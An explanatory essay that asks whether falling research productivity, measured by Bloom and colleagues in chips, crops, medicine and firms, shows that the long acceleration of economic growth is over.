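# Declining research productivity as evidence that accelerating growth is over

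## Two growth records that point in opposite directions

The world economy's annual growth rate has risen over the last ten thousand years from a few hundredths of one per cent to about 3 per cent. But in the richest countries, income per person has grown at roughly 2 per cent a year for a century and a half, with no lasting rise in the rate, even though the number of researchers has multiplied. Each researcher therefore adds less to the growth rate than one did in the 1930s. People often take this as proof that the long acceleration is over.

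Forecasts for this century depend heavily on which of the two records one extends. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares them. Extending the recent record gives growth in income per person of about 2 per cent a year until 2100, while extending the long one gives explosive growth within a few decades. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of world output above 30 per cent a year. At that rate the world economy doubles in under three years, compared with about 23 years at 3 per cent. Going by the data alone, Davidson gives some weight to both records, favouring the recent one for the near future, because its data are better, and the long one for later decades.

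Both records curve upward on an ordinary graph, so the difference between them is easy to miss. Growth at a fixed percentage is exponential. An economy that starts with an output of 100 and grows at 2 per cent every year reaches 200 after 35 years, 400 after 70 and 800 after 105. Growth accelerates, or becomes super-exponential, only if the percentage rises. Suppose a second economy also starts at 100 and 2 per cent, but its growth rate doubles each time its output doubles. It also reaches 200 after 35 years, but then it grows at 4 per cent and reaches 400 less than 18 years later. At 8 per cent it takes nine more years to reach 800, for a total of about 62 years, compared with 105 for the first economy.

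### The long record

World output over the very long run has looked more like the second economy. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, assembled a series that starts in 10,000 BCE at 1.6 billion dollars a year in 1990 prices, which is 4 million people times a subsistence income of 400 dollars each. The series reaches 741 billion dollars in 1820 and about 74 trillion in 2019, twice the figure for 2000. Davidson calculates from the same data that yearly growth first passed 0.03 per cent in 5000 BCE, 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took some 6,400 years and the second about 500.

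The figures for years before 1800 are rough because they are mostly population estimates multiplied by an income close to subsistence. In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) allows that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1500 CE.

Economists can separate growth in income per person from growth in population over the last two thousand years, but only for Western Europe and the United States. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (2015), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, does this using Angus Maddison's historical estimates.

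| Period | Income per person, growth per year | Population, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | −0.03% | 0.01% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 1500–1820 | 0.15% | 0.28% |
| 1820–1900 | 1.24% | 1.01% |
| 1900–2006 | 1.94% | 0.76% |

Between 1000 and 1820, most of the growth in output came from population growth. In the twentieth century, population growth slowed while incomes grew faster than before, so the acceleration in the last row comes entirely from faster growth in income per person.

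Roodman wanted to know whether one simple rule could describe the whole series. In a technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he built on an equation in which the growth rate depends on the size of the economy:

growth rate of output = s × (output)^B

Here s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is above zero, a bigger economy grows faster. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Leaving aside random shocks and depreciation, each doubling of output then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so each doubling takes about 68 per cent as long as the one before it. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes under 14 and the one after that a little over nine. The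 infinite series of doublings adds up to about 63 years, so the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

Roodman's full model includes random shocks to represent plagues, wars and lucky inventions. Output is still almost certain to go to infinity, although he had hoped the shocks would make this only a possibility. When the fitted model starts from output in 2019, the median date for reaching infinity is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side, and the probability of never reaching it is about 1 in 10^69.

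Roodman points out that infinite output is physically impossible, and suggests reading the result as a sign that output may yet grow enormously or that the system is unstable and may break down. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a similar curve to world population and projected an infinite number of people on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and population growth peaked in 1968, at 2.1 per cent a year. Roodman tested his own model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and comparing its predictions with the next observation. Actual output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulated paths, so growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the earlier pattern would suggest. All four observations since 1990 came out low, because growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicted.

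The nineteenth-century miss leaves room for another explanation of the long-run speed-up in growth. Davidson notes that most economic papers on the very long run attribute it to a single structural change around the industrial revolution, such as a move to production methods that need less land. If growth sped up once rather than continuously, the long record gives less reason to expect it to speed up again.

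### The recent record

For the recent past, economists mostly look at frontier growth, which is the growth of income per person in the technologically leading countries. A poorer country can grow very fast by adopting existing technology, as Japan did, but only until it catches up. World output growth kept rising from 1900 to 1960 because more countries were catching up. Frontier growth is a better measure of how fast new technology raises incomes, and economists usually use the United States to represent the frontier.

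American income per person rose nearly 17-fold between 1870 and 2014, from around 3,000 dollars to more than 50,000 in 2009 prices. Growth averaged 2.03 per cent a year from 1870 to 2007. Jones finds that the average was 1.76 per cent before 1929 and 2.23 per cent after it, which on its own might suggest a slow acceleration. Within the later period, however, growth slowed from 2.50 per cent between 1950 and 1973 to 1.93 per cent between 1973 and 2007. Ritter (2026), in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, puts growth at about 1.4 per cent a year since 2000, while the number of researchers has more than doubled since the early 1970s.

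The last century and a half of steady growth follows ten thousand years of acceleration, but growth has paused before. The first row of the table above covers a thousand years in which Western incomes did not grow. World growth slowed in the same millennium, and Davidson uses that slowdown to argue that 120 years without a rise in the growth rate is too short a time to rule out another one. Roodman goes further and treats the steadiness as the real puzzle. In standard growth models where people build up every input, including technology, out of output, growth almost never settles at a constant positive rate. It does so only when the modeller assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate of its own. These arguments don't identify a cause for the recent steadiness, and the fall in output per researcher looks like an obvious candidate.

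### Researchers, ideas and the growth rate

To connect research with growth, economists usually measure technology by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. If a country's labour and capital together grow by 1 per cent and its output grows by 3 per cent, TFP has grown by about 2 per cent. Output per hour in American private business grew by 2.5 per cent a year from 1948 to 2013. Jones attributes 2.0 percentage points of that to TFP, including the effect of the extra capital that better technology brings about. But TFP is a residual that captures whatever labour and capital do not explain, so it rises when people invent things and also when, for example, employers stop shutting talented women out of the professions.

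New technology comes from ideas, which everyone can use once one person has found them. A firm that wants to equip a million workers with computers needs a million computers, but somebody has to write the code for a spreadsheet only once. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, uses this example to explain why income per person depends on the total stock of ideas and not on ideas per person. This is also why the number of people looking for ideas matters so much.

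The measure of that search is research effort, which is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. Spending of 10 billion dollars at a wage of 100,000 dollars is a research effort of 100,000 researchers. If the wage doubles and spending does not, research effort halves. Research productivity is then the growth rate of technology divided by research effort, and the two definitions together give the equation on which the whole debate turns:

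growth = research productivity × researchers

This is true by definition. It becomes a theory when somebody adds a claim about how research productivity behaves. In 1990 Paul Romer assumed that it is constant, in the model for which he later won a Nobel prize. If every million researchers add one percentage point to growth, two million produce growth of 2 per cent a year for as long as they keep working, and four million produce 4 per cent. Under this assumption, a government that permanently pays for more researchers gets permanently faster growth.

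Romer's assumption fits the long record quite well. If more people means more people with ideas, and research productivity holds steady, a growing population will bring a rising growth rate. But the assumption fits the recent record badly, as Jones objected in 1995. American research effort had grown enormously over the twentieth century, while growth in TFP and in income per person had been flat or falling. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) later found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Had research productivity stayed constant, a 23-fold rise in effort would have raised growth from 2 per cent to 46 per cent. Ritter concludes that Romer's prediction is "completely rejected by the data from postwar America".

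Research productivity measures percentage improvements, so it would fall even if a steady stream of inventions each added the same absolute amount to output. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Jones's alternative to Romer lets research productivity change as technology advances. In the form he gives it in his 2021 paper, the idea production function (the equation linking research effort and existing technology to the growth of technology) is:

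growth rate of technology = S^λ ÷ A^β

S is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If it is below one, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles their results. The exponent β (beta) sets how fast research productivity falls as technology advances. When β is zero and λ is one, the equation reduces to Romer's. When β is one, each doubling of technology halves research productivity, and a higher β makes the fall steeper.

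If β is above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Growth holds steady only if the top of the fraction rises as fast as the bottom, which means that λ times the growth rate of research effort must equal β times the growth rate of technology. In the long run, technology therefore grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. That ratio, the returns to research (r), is the percentage by which technology eventually rises for each extra one per cent of research effort. If r were one half, research effort would have to grow by 4 per cent a year to keep technology growing at 2 per cent. Under this theory, which economists call semi-endogenous growth, the steady 2 per cent growth of the last 150 years required ever more researchers.

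Growth accelerated in the past because more people found more ideas. Research productivity has since fallen so far that a huge expansion of research has barely kept growth level. The pessimistic conclusion is that the force behind the acceleration is used up, and that growth will stay near 2 per cent or fall below it.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on why research productivity fell and whether that fall stopped growth from accelerating. There are five main explanations. Researchers may have found the easy ideas first, so that each further one per cent of technology takes more work. Ritter says many economists hold this view. Population may be the cause instead, because from about 1880 people in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so extra output no longer led to more people who could look for ideas. The fall may also be partly an artefact of measurement. Equitable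 Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the Bloom paper, raises this suspicion and questions the use of constant percentage growth as the benchmark. Researchers may be finding ideas as easily as ever while the economy gets less growth from each one, for example because of problems in the markets that bring new products to buyers. Finally, a larger economy makes more kinds of product, and if research spreads across all of them, the number of researchers working on any one product may hardly have risen.

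## What was measured in chips, crops, medicine and whole economies

Most of the evidence for falling research productivity comes from a study by Bloom and colleagues, circulated as a working paper in 2017 and published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares the rate of improvement with the amount of research behind it for computer chips, four crops, new drugs, cancer and heart disease, listed companies, and the American economy as a whole. Research effort rose in every case, and in nearly every case it rose faster than the rate of improvement.

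The cases are not a random sample, because Bloom and colleagues needed records of progress in a field and of the research that produced it, and few fields have both. They wanted to include the falling price of light, which has a good historical series, but did not know how to add up the research on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which all made light cheaper. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) quotes their explanation to show how hard it is to match research to progress.

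### Why the authors divide research spending by wages

For most of these fields, the available records cover research spending, not the number of researchers, and using raw spending would be misleading. Suppose a country with a fixed population always spends 2 per cent of its output on research, and its technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Its output, wages and research spending then also grow by about 2 per cent a year. Research productivity, calculated as growth divided by spending, would appear to fall by 2 per cent a year, even though the same number of people produces the same growth every year. Spending divided by the wage stays constant, so research productivity calculated from it stays constant too.

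Research effort here is research spending divided by a scientist's pay, so it includes equipment and materials as well as people. Matt Clancy's essay for the OECD, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find? A Short Review of the Evidence* (2023), gives the example of an industry that spends 80 million dollars on research when a scientist earns 80,000. Its research effort is 1,000, but if half the money goes on equipment and materials, it employs only 500 scientists.

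Dividing spending by wages also adjusts for talent. If an industry hires the best researchers first and weaker ones later at lower pay, its spending and its research effort both rise by less than its headcount.

Bloom and colleagues use the average income of American men with at least four years of college as the wage measure. Many more people go to college than in the past, so the average graduate may be less able than before. If so, the pay of an equally able graduate has risen faster than this average, and research effort has grown more slowly than estimated. Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with output per person in place of the graduate wage and got similar results.

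### The American economy

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues compared TFP growth in each decade since the 1930s with national investment in "intellectual property products". This category of the national accounts is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. By this measure, research effort grew 4.3 per cent a year and research productivity fell 5.1 per cent a year.

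Research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s because research effort rose by a factor of 23 while total factor productivity growth slowed by a factor of about 1.8. The result therefore depends mainly on the data for research effort.

The rate of decline varied. Research productivity dropped about five-fold between the 1930s and the 1960s and eight-fold between the 1960s and the 2000s. It rose slightly from the 1980s to the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered by more than research effort increased. Between the 1980s and the 2000s it fell by a factor of only 1.7, and rising effort accounts for all of that decline.

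Bloom and colleagues summarise the trend as a halving of research productivity about every 13 years. To keep growth constant, the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years. Research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year, doubling about every 16 years, and TFP growth slipped.

These totals leave out foreign research, which also raises American productivity, and they cannot show whether research became harder in any particular field. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied narrower fields, where they could match research more closely to its results.

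### Computer chips

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. That is growth of 35 per cent a year with continuous compounding. To measure the research behind it, Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 semiconductor equipment makers from around the world. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues treat the growth of chip density as constant, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8 per cent a year. If Moore's law has slowed, the true fall is larger.

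The size of the fall depends on which research one counts, since large electronics firms do much research unrelated to transistor density. The narrowest count of the whole industry includes only a share of each firm's research, equal to the share of its patents that are in semiconductors. At Intel this share fell from 75 per cent in 1970 to 8 per cent in 2010. On this count, research productivity falls by a factor of 8. A broader count, which includes all the research of specialised chip firms but gives less weight to conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung, produces a factor of 26.

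Counting only Intel's research gives a 347-fold fall in research productivity. But Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so its research budget grew far more than the industry's. A study that missed early leaders such as Fairchild would badly exaggerate the decline. Bloom and colleagues tried to include these firms, but acknowledge that missing research in the early years could still bias their results.

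Chip makers also benefit from discoveries in other fields, such as materials science, that their own research budgets do not pay for. These discoveries make chip research look more productive than it is. They could create a false decline in measured productivity only if they had helped chip makers more in the 1970s than they do now, and the authors know of no evidence for that.

### Crop yields

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 per cent a year on average. Bloom and colleagues smoothed the yearly figures to remove the effects of weather, then measured growth over five-year periods. They combined public and private research spending into a narrow count, which covers only cross-breeding and genetic modification of seeds, and a broader one that also includes crop protection research, such as developing herbicides and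 pesticides.

| Crop, 1969–2009 | Seed research: effort | Seed research: research productivity | With crop protection: effort | With crop protection: research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | up 23.0-fold | down 52.2-fold | up 5.3-fold | down 12.0-fold |
| Soybeans | up 23.4-fold | down 18.7-fold | up 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold |
| Cotton | up 10.6-fold | down 3.8-fold | up 1.7-fold | up about 1.7-fold |
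| Wheat | up 6.1-fold | down 11.7-fold | up 2.0-fold | down 3.8-fold |

Growth equals research productivity times research effort, so the table also implies how much yield growth changed. For corn, effort rose 23-fold while research productivity fell to one fifty-second of its starting level, so yields grew less than half as fast at the end as at the start. Wheat yields grew about half as fast, soybean yields about a quarter faster, and cotton yields nearly three times as fast.

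Cotton is the only case in the study where research productivity rose, and it rose only when crop protection was counted along with seed research. This combined research grew by 1.3 per cent a year while yield growth sped up, so each researcher added more to growth in 2009 than in 1969. Seed research alone grew more than ten-fold, and by that measure research productivity fell for cotton too.

Seed research grew faster than the broader research total for all four crops. Research productivity for corn fell 52-fold when only seed research is counted and 12-fold on the broader count, a wide range for a field whose spending is relatively well documented. For three of the four crops, the direction of change is the same on both counts.

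### New drugs and years of life

In medicine, Bloom and colleagues dropped the percentage measure. They first counted new molecular entities, which are drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for the first time. They measured research effort with an annual spending survey by the industry's American trade association. Between 1970 and 2014, research effort rose nine-fold. New drugs per unit of effort fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered, leaving a five-fold fall over the whole period.

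This fall does not depend on expecting constant percentage growth, because output is measured as the number of new drugs, not as percentage growth in the stock of drugs. But a cure for a common cancer and a minor variant of an existing pill each count as one drug.

They therefore also estimated the years of life that medical progress saves. American life expectancy at birth has risen by about 1.8 years a decade since 1950, in a straight line and not by a constant percentage, so they again used an absolute measure. For each disease the calculation is:

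years of life saved per person = share of deaths from the disease × years lost by each person who dies of it × percentage fall in its death rate

Suppose a disease causes a quarter of all deaths, each victim loses 12 years of life, and the death rate from the disease falls by 2 per cent. Each person then gains an average of 0.25 × 12 × 0.02 = 0.06 years, or 60 years per 1,000 people.

Figures for research spending by disease are hard to find, so Bloom and colleagues instead counted the scientific publications about each disease, and then counted only those that reported clinical trials.

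| Disease | Period | Publications | Years saved per publication | Trials | Years saved per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | up 3.5-fold | down 1.2-fold | up 14.1-fold | down 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | up 5.9-fold | down 8.2-fold | up 16.3-fold | down 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | up 5.1-fold | down 5.3-fold | up 24.2-fold | down 25.3-fold |

For all cancers together, the conclusion depends heavily on how research is measured. Years of life saved per publication hardly fell over three decades, while years saved per trial fell by almost 80 per cent.

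Research productivity for all cancers and for breast cancer rose substantially from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell. In 1985 each cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and in 2006 with just over one. For breast cancer the figure dropped from around 16 years to less than one. Bloom and colleagues conclude that ideas in some fields may become easier to find before they become harder.

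### Eroom's law up to 2026

Drug industry analysts noticed the decline before economists measured it this way. Jack Scannell, who studies the industry, named it Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards. According to Soft Machines' *Eroom's law strikes again*, the law is that the productivity of pharmaceutical research has fallen exponentially for decades.

Eroom's law usually refers to drugs per dollar, so part of the rise in the cost of a drug reflects higher pay for scientists. Bloom and colleagues remove that effect by dividing spending by wages. Their five-fold fall is therefore a better measure of how much harder it has become to find a drug, though both measures show a decline.

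The reported partial recovery after 2007 raised the question of whether Eroom's law had ended. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examined the accounts of the 200 largest drug companies, drug approvals, and more than 80,000 clinical trials between 2012 and 2023. It put research and development costs at over 3.5 billion dollars per new drug, after five decades of declining efficiency. Efficiency had recently stabilised, but the industry's difficulties continued.

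Expected returns on drug development have improved since then. The consultancy Deloitte calculates the yearly return large drug companies can expect on their investment in late-stage drugs. Its *Navigating the GLP boom* reports that this return rose for a third year running, to 7.0 per cent in 2025. Much of the increase came from GLP-1 drugs, which treat obesity and diabetes. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* puts the return without them at 2.9 per cent and reports that the cost of developing each drug was still rising, to 2.67 billion dollars.

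A higher return can come from a few drugs that sell extremely well, even if each new drug takes as much research as before or more, and this seems to have happened in 2025. The number of drugs in development fell from 23,875 at the start of 2025 to 22,940 a year later. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* reports that a change in data collection explains part of the drop, but that companies had also started fewer projects. So far, the fall in drugs per research dollar has levelled off on some measures, but there is no sign of a lasting reversal.

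### Listed companies

Chips, crops and medicine make up only part of the economy, so Bloom and colleagues also examined publicly traded American companies. They started with 15,128 firms that had reported research spending since 1980 and kept those they could follow for at least two decades. Because no one can count a firm's ideas directly, they used growth in its sales, stock market value, workforce, or sales per worker as a proxy.

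Research productivity fell on all four measures, at average rates between 4.2 and 14.5 per cent a year. Measured by sales, it fell 3.9-fold among the 1,712 firms with two decades of data, 9.2-fold among the 469 with three, and 40-fold among the 149 with four. Across all the samples, the average fall was about 9 per cent a year, which compounds to roughly 15-fold over thirty years.

Research productivity fell at most firms, but individual firms differed widely from the average. It rose at 22 per cent of the firms with two decades of data, 12 per cent of those with three and 15 per cent of those with four. It changed by less than 1 per cent a year at fewer than 5 per cent of firms in each group, so hardly any fitted the assumption of constant research productivity used in many growth models.

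The figures for firms are weaker evidence than those for chips or crops. As Clancy points out, a firm's sales can grow because it enters a larger market, without any change in its technology. Bloom and colleagues also left out decades in which a firm's sales shrank, reasoning that innovation does not cause sales to fall. This could have distorted the comparison, so they put these cases back in and counted any growth rate below 1 per cent as 1 per cent. Research productivity then fell 7.9-fold over three decades instead of 9.2-fold.

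All four measures are of a firm's growth, not the number of its inventions. Patents per unit of research have increased, according to the study of American firms described in Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026).

### Other countries

The pattern also appears outside the United States. Boeing and Hünermund, whose results Clancy reviews, repeated the company analysis for China and Germany. In both countries, firms needed more and more research to achieve the same percentage growth. Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019) looked at TFP in a wider group of countries and industries between 1996 and 2015 and found that research productivity declined there too, with some exceptions.

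Agreement between countries makes it less likely that something specific to American companies or policy caused the fall in research productivity. But these researchers used the same kinds of data as Bloom and colleagues and would share many of their errors, so the check is not fully independent. The period since 1996 is also short, and it includes the financial crisis of 2008.

### How steeply returns diminish

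A fall in research productivity does not by itself show how quickly a field is getting harder. Research productivity also falls faster in a field that advances faster. To separate the two effects, economists use the idea production function, here with a constant α (alpha) that sets how much growth a given amount of research produces at a given level of technology:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

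A is again the level of technology and S is research effort. Bloom and colleagues set λ equal to one, which assumes no duplication of work. They argue that dividing by wages already accounts for less talented recruits, and that duplication should matter less when research expands gradually than when it doubles in a single year. There is also no agreed alternative value of λ.

With λ equal to one, dividing both sides by S gives:

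research productivity = α × A^(−β)

Each 1 per cent rise in technology therefore lowers research productivity by about β per cent. Dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology gives an estimate of β. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7 per cent a year while density grew by 35 per cent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the American economy, research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year while TFP grew by about 1.5 per cent, so β is more than 3.

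The working paper gives a more exact figure of 3.4 for the economy. Erdil and colleagues report that the published article revises this to 3.1. The other values in the table below come from the working paper.

| Case | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | about −5% | 3.1 |
| Computer chips | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | −6.2% | 4.5 |
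| Soybeans, seed research only | −7.3% | 6.3 |
| Wheat, seed research only | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Cotton, seed research only | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | +1.3% | −0.9 |
| Listed firms, sales over three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

The negative value for cotton means that further improvements became easier as yields rose. Everywhere else they became harder.

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have the lowest positive β in the table because they improved so much. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. With a β of 0.2, each doubling lowered research productivity by 13 per cent, and 21 of those reductions compound to an 18-fold fall. TFP growing at 1.5 per cent a year takes 46 years to double, so American TFP has doubled less than twice since the 1930s. With the economy's β of 3.1, each doubling cuts research productivity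 by a factor of almost nine.

Chip makers kept expanding their research because demand for better chips kept growing. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand grew because so many industries use computers, which made further progress worth paying for even as it became more expensive. Expanding research does not by itself produce rapid progress. Research on corn seed grew by 7.8 per cent a year, slightly faster than research on chips, but corn yields grew only slowly, and the estimate of β was 7.2.

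Comparisons of β between fields also depend on the choice of units. If a chip's usefulness rose only with the square root of its density, chips would have improved by 17.5 per cent a year instead of 35, and their β would be 0.4. Erdil and colleagues note that it is often unclear which version of a measure is right. But no plausible choice would bring the β for chips near the economy's 3.1.

With λ equal to one and β equal to 3.1, the returns to research (r) are 1/3.1, or about 0.32. One per cent more research effort eventually raises technology by about a third of one per cent, and a permanent doubling raises it by about 25 per cent. To keep TFP growing at 1.5 per cent a year, research effort must grow by 3.1 × 1.5, or about 4.7 per cent a year, doubling about every 15 years. Bloom and colleagues give 13 years because they worked from the measured fall in research productivity in their 2017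 summary, 5.3 per cent a year.

Erdil and colleagues re-estimated these numbers from the same American data for 1948 to 2014, using a model that allows for random shocks to TFP. Their best estimates were 5.4 for β, with a standard error of 2.5, and 1.3 for λ, with a standard error of about 0.8. Both estimates are very uncertain because TFP and research effort rose almost in step, with a correlation of 0.974. This makes it nearly impossible to tell whether research gives strong returns that diminish steeply or weaker returns that diminish gently. For this purpose, the 67 years of data provide about as much information as three independent observations.

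The ratio of λ to β, r, is more certain. Erdil and colleagues put it at 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06, after excluding simulations in which more research slowed progress. Dividing average TFP growth of 1.41 per cent a year by average growth in research effort of 5.15 per cent gives 0.27. The β of 3.1 therefore depends on assuming that λ is one. If λ were three quarters, β would also be about a quarter lower, and r would stay the same.

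Erdil and colleagues also tested whether research effort affects TFP at all, and could not rule out that it has no effect (p = 0.13). Two smooth upward trends contain little information about cause and effect, so this result does not show that research is useless. But the estimate of about 0.3 for r depends on the assumption that research drives TFP, and the evidence for that has to come from outside these data.

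## The view that the easy ideas have been used up

The most familiar explanation for falling research productivity is depletion, meaning that researchers have already found the easy ideas. It would explain declines in fields as different as microchips, wheat and heart disease.

### Inventions that can happen only once

The economist Robert Gordon makes the best-known historical case for depletion, mainly in his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argues that a cluster of inventions transformed American life between 1870 and 1970, including electricity, running water and sewers, the internal combustion engine and modern medicine. Each brought a gain that a country can have only once. Running water frees a household from carrying buckets, and better plumbing cannot free it from that work again. Once clean water has prevented most infant deaths from infectious disease, few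 remain to prevent. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by about 1960, and has hardly sped up since.

Gordon thinks computers and the internet changed a narrower part of life, mainly entertainment, communication and office work, and raised productivity growth for only about a decade from the mid-1990s. He expects slow growth to continue, partly because the population is ageing and education levels are no longer rising as they once did. His history is a good explanation of why growth slowed after the early 1970s, but weaker evidence about the future, because nobody in 1870 could have listed the inventions of the next hundred years either.

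Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, popularised the phrase "low-hanging fruit" for this idea in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He applied it not only to inventions but also to the free land America once had to settle and its many clever children who had never had much schooling. But he considers the stagnation temporary, writing in his subtitle that America "got sick, and will (eventually) feel better", and he expects new breakthroughs to bring back faster growth.

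In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond uses the depletion of easy ideas to argue against forecasts of explosive growth. Those forecasts rely on a feedback loop in which more output supports more researchers, whose ideas raise output again. Hammond thinks the results of Bloom and colleagues seriously weaken these forecasts. The forecasters answer that the loop can still speed up at the measured returns to research of about 0.32, provided that machines can do the research. Hammond doubts that returns will stay at 0.32. He expects each researcher to add less as their number grows, so that returns drift towards zero unless there is a major breakthrough.

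Hammond draws on the economist Thomas Philippon, who finds that TFP tends to rise by the same amount each year, not by the same percentage. If TFP starts at 100 and gains two points a year, it grows by 2 per cent at first but by only 1 per cent once it reaches 200. In 130 years of American data, Philippon finds only one lasting change in the size of the annual gain, around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. Hammond expects AI to make the annual gains larger again. Growth would then jump, perhaps dramatically, and fade as people "eventually pick all the fruit". His prediction that returns will fall towards zero is the weak point, because he offers no measurement of such a fall and the American data are too limited to show whether returns have changed.

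### Why each record takes longer to beat

Samuel Kortum published a precise model of depletion in 1997. In its simplest form, each research project is like a draw from a lottery with fixed odds. Technology improves only when a draw produces a technique better than the best one already in use. Most draws produce worse techniques, which firms discard.

Suppose each project produces a random number. The first is a record by default. The second has one chance in two of beating it, the tenth has one chance in ten of being the best so far, and the hundredth has one in a hundred. A hundred projects produce about five records on average, and a thousand produce about seven and a half, so the last 900 projects add only slightly more than two. Records become rarer even though researchers are no worse, because each new record is harder to beat.

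The effect on growth also depends on how far each new record exceeds the old one. Suppose the chance that a project beats technology level A is 1/A³. One project in eight then succeeds at level 2, one in 64 at level 4, and one in 512 at level 8. Each success raises the level by 50% on average, however high it already is. Growth per project therefore falls eight-fold whenever technology doubles, and steady growth requires eight times as many projects a year after each doubling. This is the idea production function with a β of 3, close to the 3.1 estimated for the American economy.

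Drug research, for example, has what Jack Scannell calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. A new medicine has to improve on the best existing ones, which stay on sale and become cheap when their patents expire. Songwriters would face the same difficulty if listeners only wanted new songs that were better than the Beatles'.

The model's main assumption is that the odds stay fixed. Ben Southwood questions this in Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022). He observes that there is less innovation in progressive rock than there was in the 1970s, but that musicians have moved on to other genres. Similarly, even if it is getting harder to fit more transistors onto a chip, it may not be getting harder to improve computing, because engineers can also stack transistors or write more efficient software. In Kortum's terms, a new field is a new lottery in which nobody has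 yet drawn a high number.

### The burden of knowledge

The economist Benjamin Jones has a different explanation of why research gets harder. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues who know the rest. Either way, each new idea takes more of researchers' time.

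Jones tested this on American inventors in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009). Each decade, their age at first invention rose by about 0.6 years and the size of their teams by about 17 per cent. They also became less likely to switch fields. In a separate study, Jones found that Nobel prizewinners and great inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning, and did not make up for the late start by producing more after middle age.

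These trends probably explain only a small part of the measured decline. Longer training reduces the number of people available for research, but the measure of research effort mainly includes people already at work, so a later start does not in itself lower what each of them adds. Ritter notes that the number of researchers has grown a great deal even after a discount for longer training. Larger teams could lower research productivity directly. But even if teams grew by 17 per cent a decade for seven decades and never produced more than the smaller teams had, output per inventor would fall about three-fold, compared with the 41-fold fall that Bloom and colleagues found.

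New knowledge can also replace old knowledge. Astronomers before Copernicus spent years mastering the loops that Ptolemy's system needed to predict the planets' positions, but their successors did not have to learn them. Tools also reduce how much people need to learn. A programmer can use a laptop without knowing how to make a chip. The rising ages and team sizes may have another cause, since funders who favour established scientists and large, cautious projects would produce the same pattern.

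### The dispute over disruptive science

If the easy discoveries are running out, one might expect researchers to extend earlier work more often and overturn it less. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, reported such a shift in 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the CD index, short for consolidation–disruption, which scores a paper by how later papers cite it:

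CD = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

The score is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only its references. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A score of 1 means that later researchers no longer cite the older work, and −1 means that they always cite it alongside the new paper. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) reports that the average score dropped by around 90 per cent between 1945 and 2010.

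The drop occurred in almost every field. Russell Funk told Marketplace in *Disruptive advancements in science are slowing, new report shows* (2023) that this surprised the team, given the low-hanging-fruit theory. Fields of very different ages are unlikely to run out of easy discoveries at the same time.

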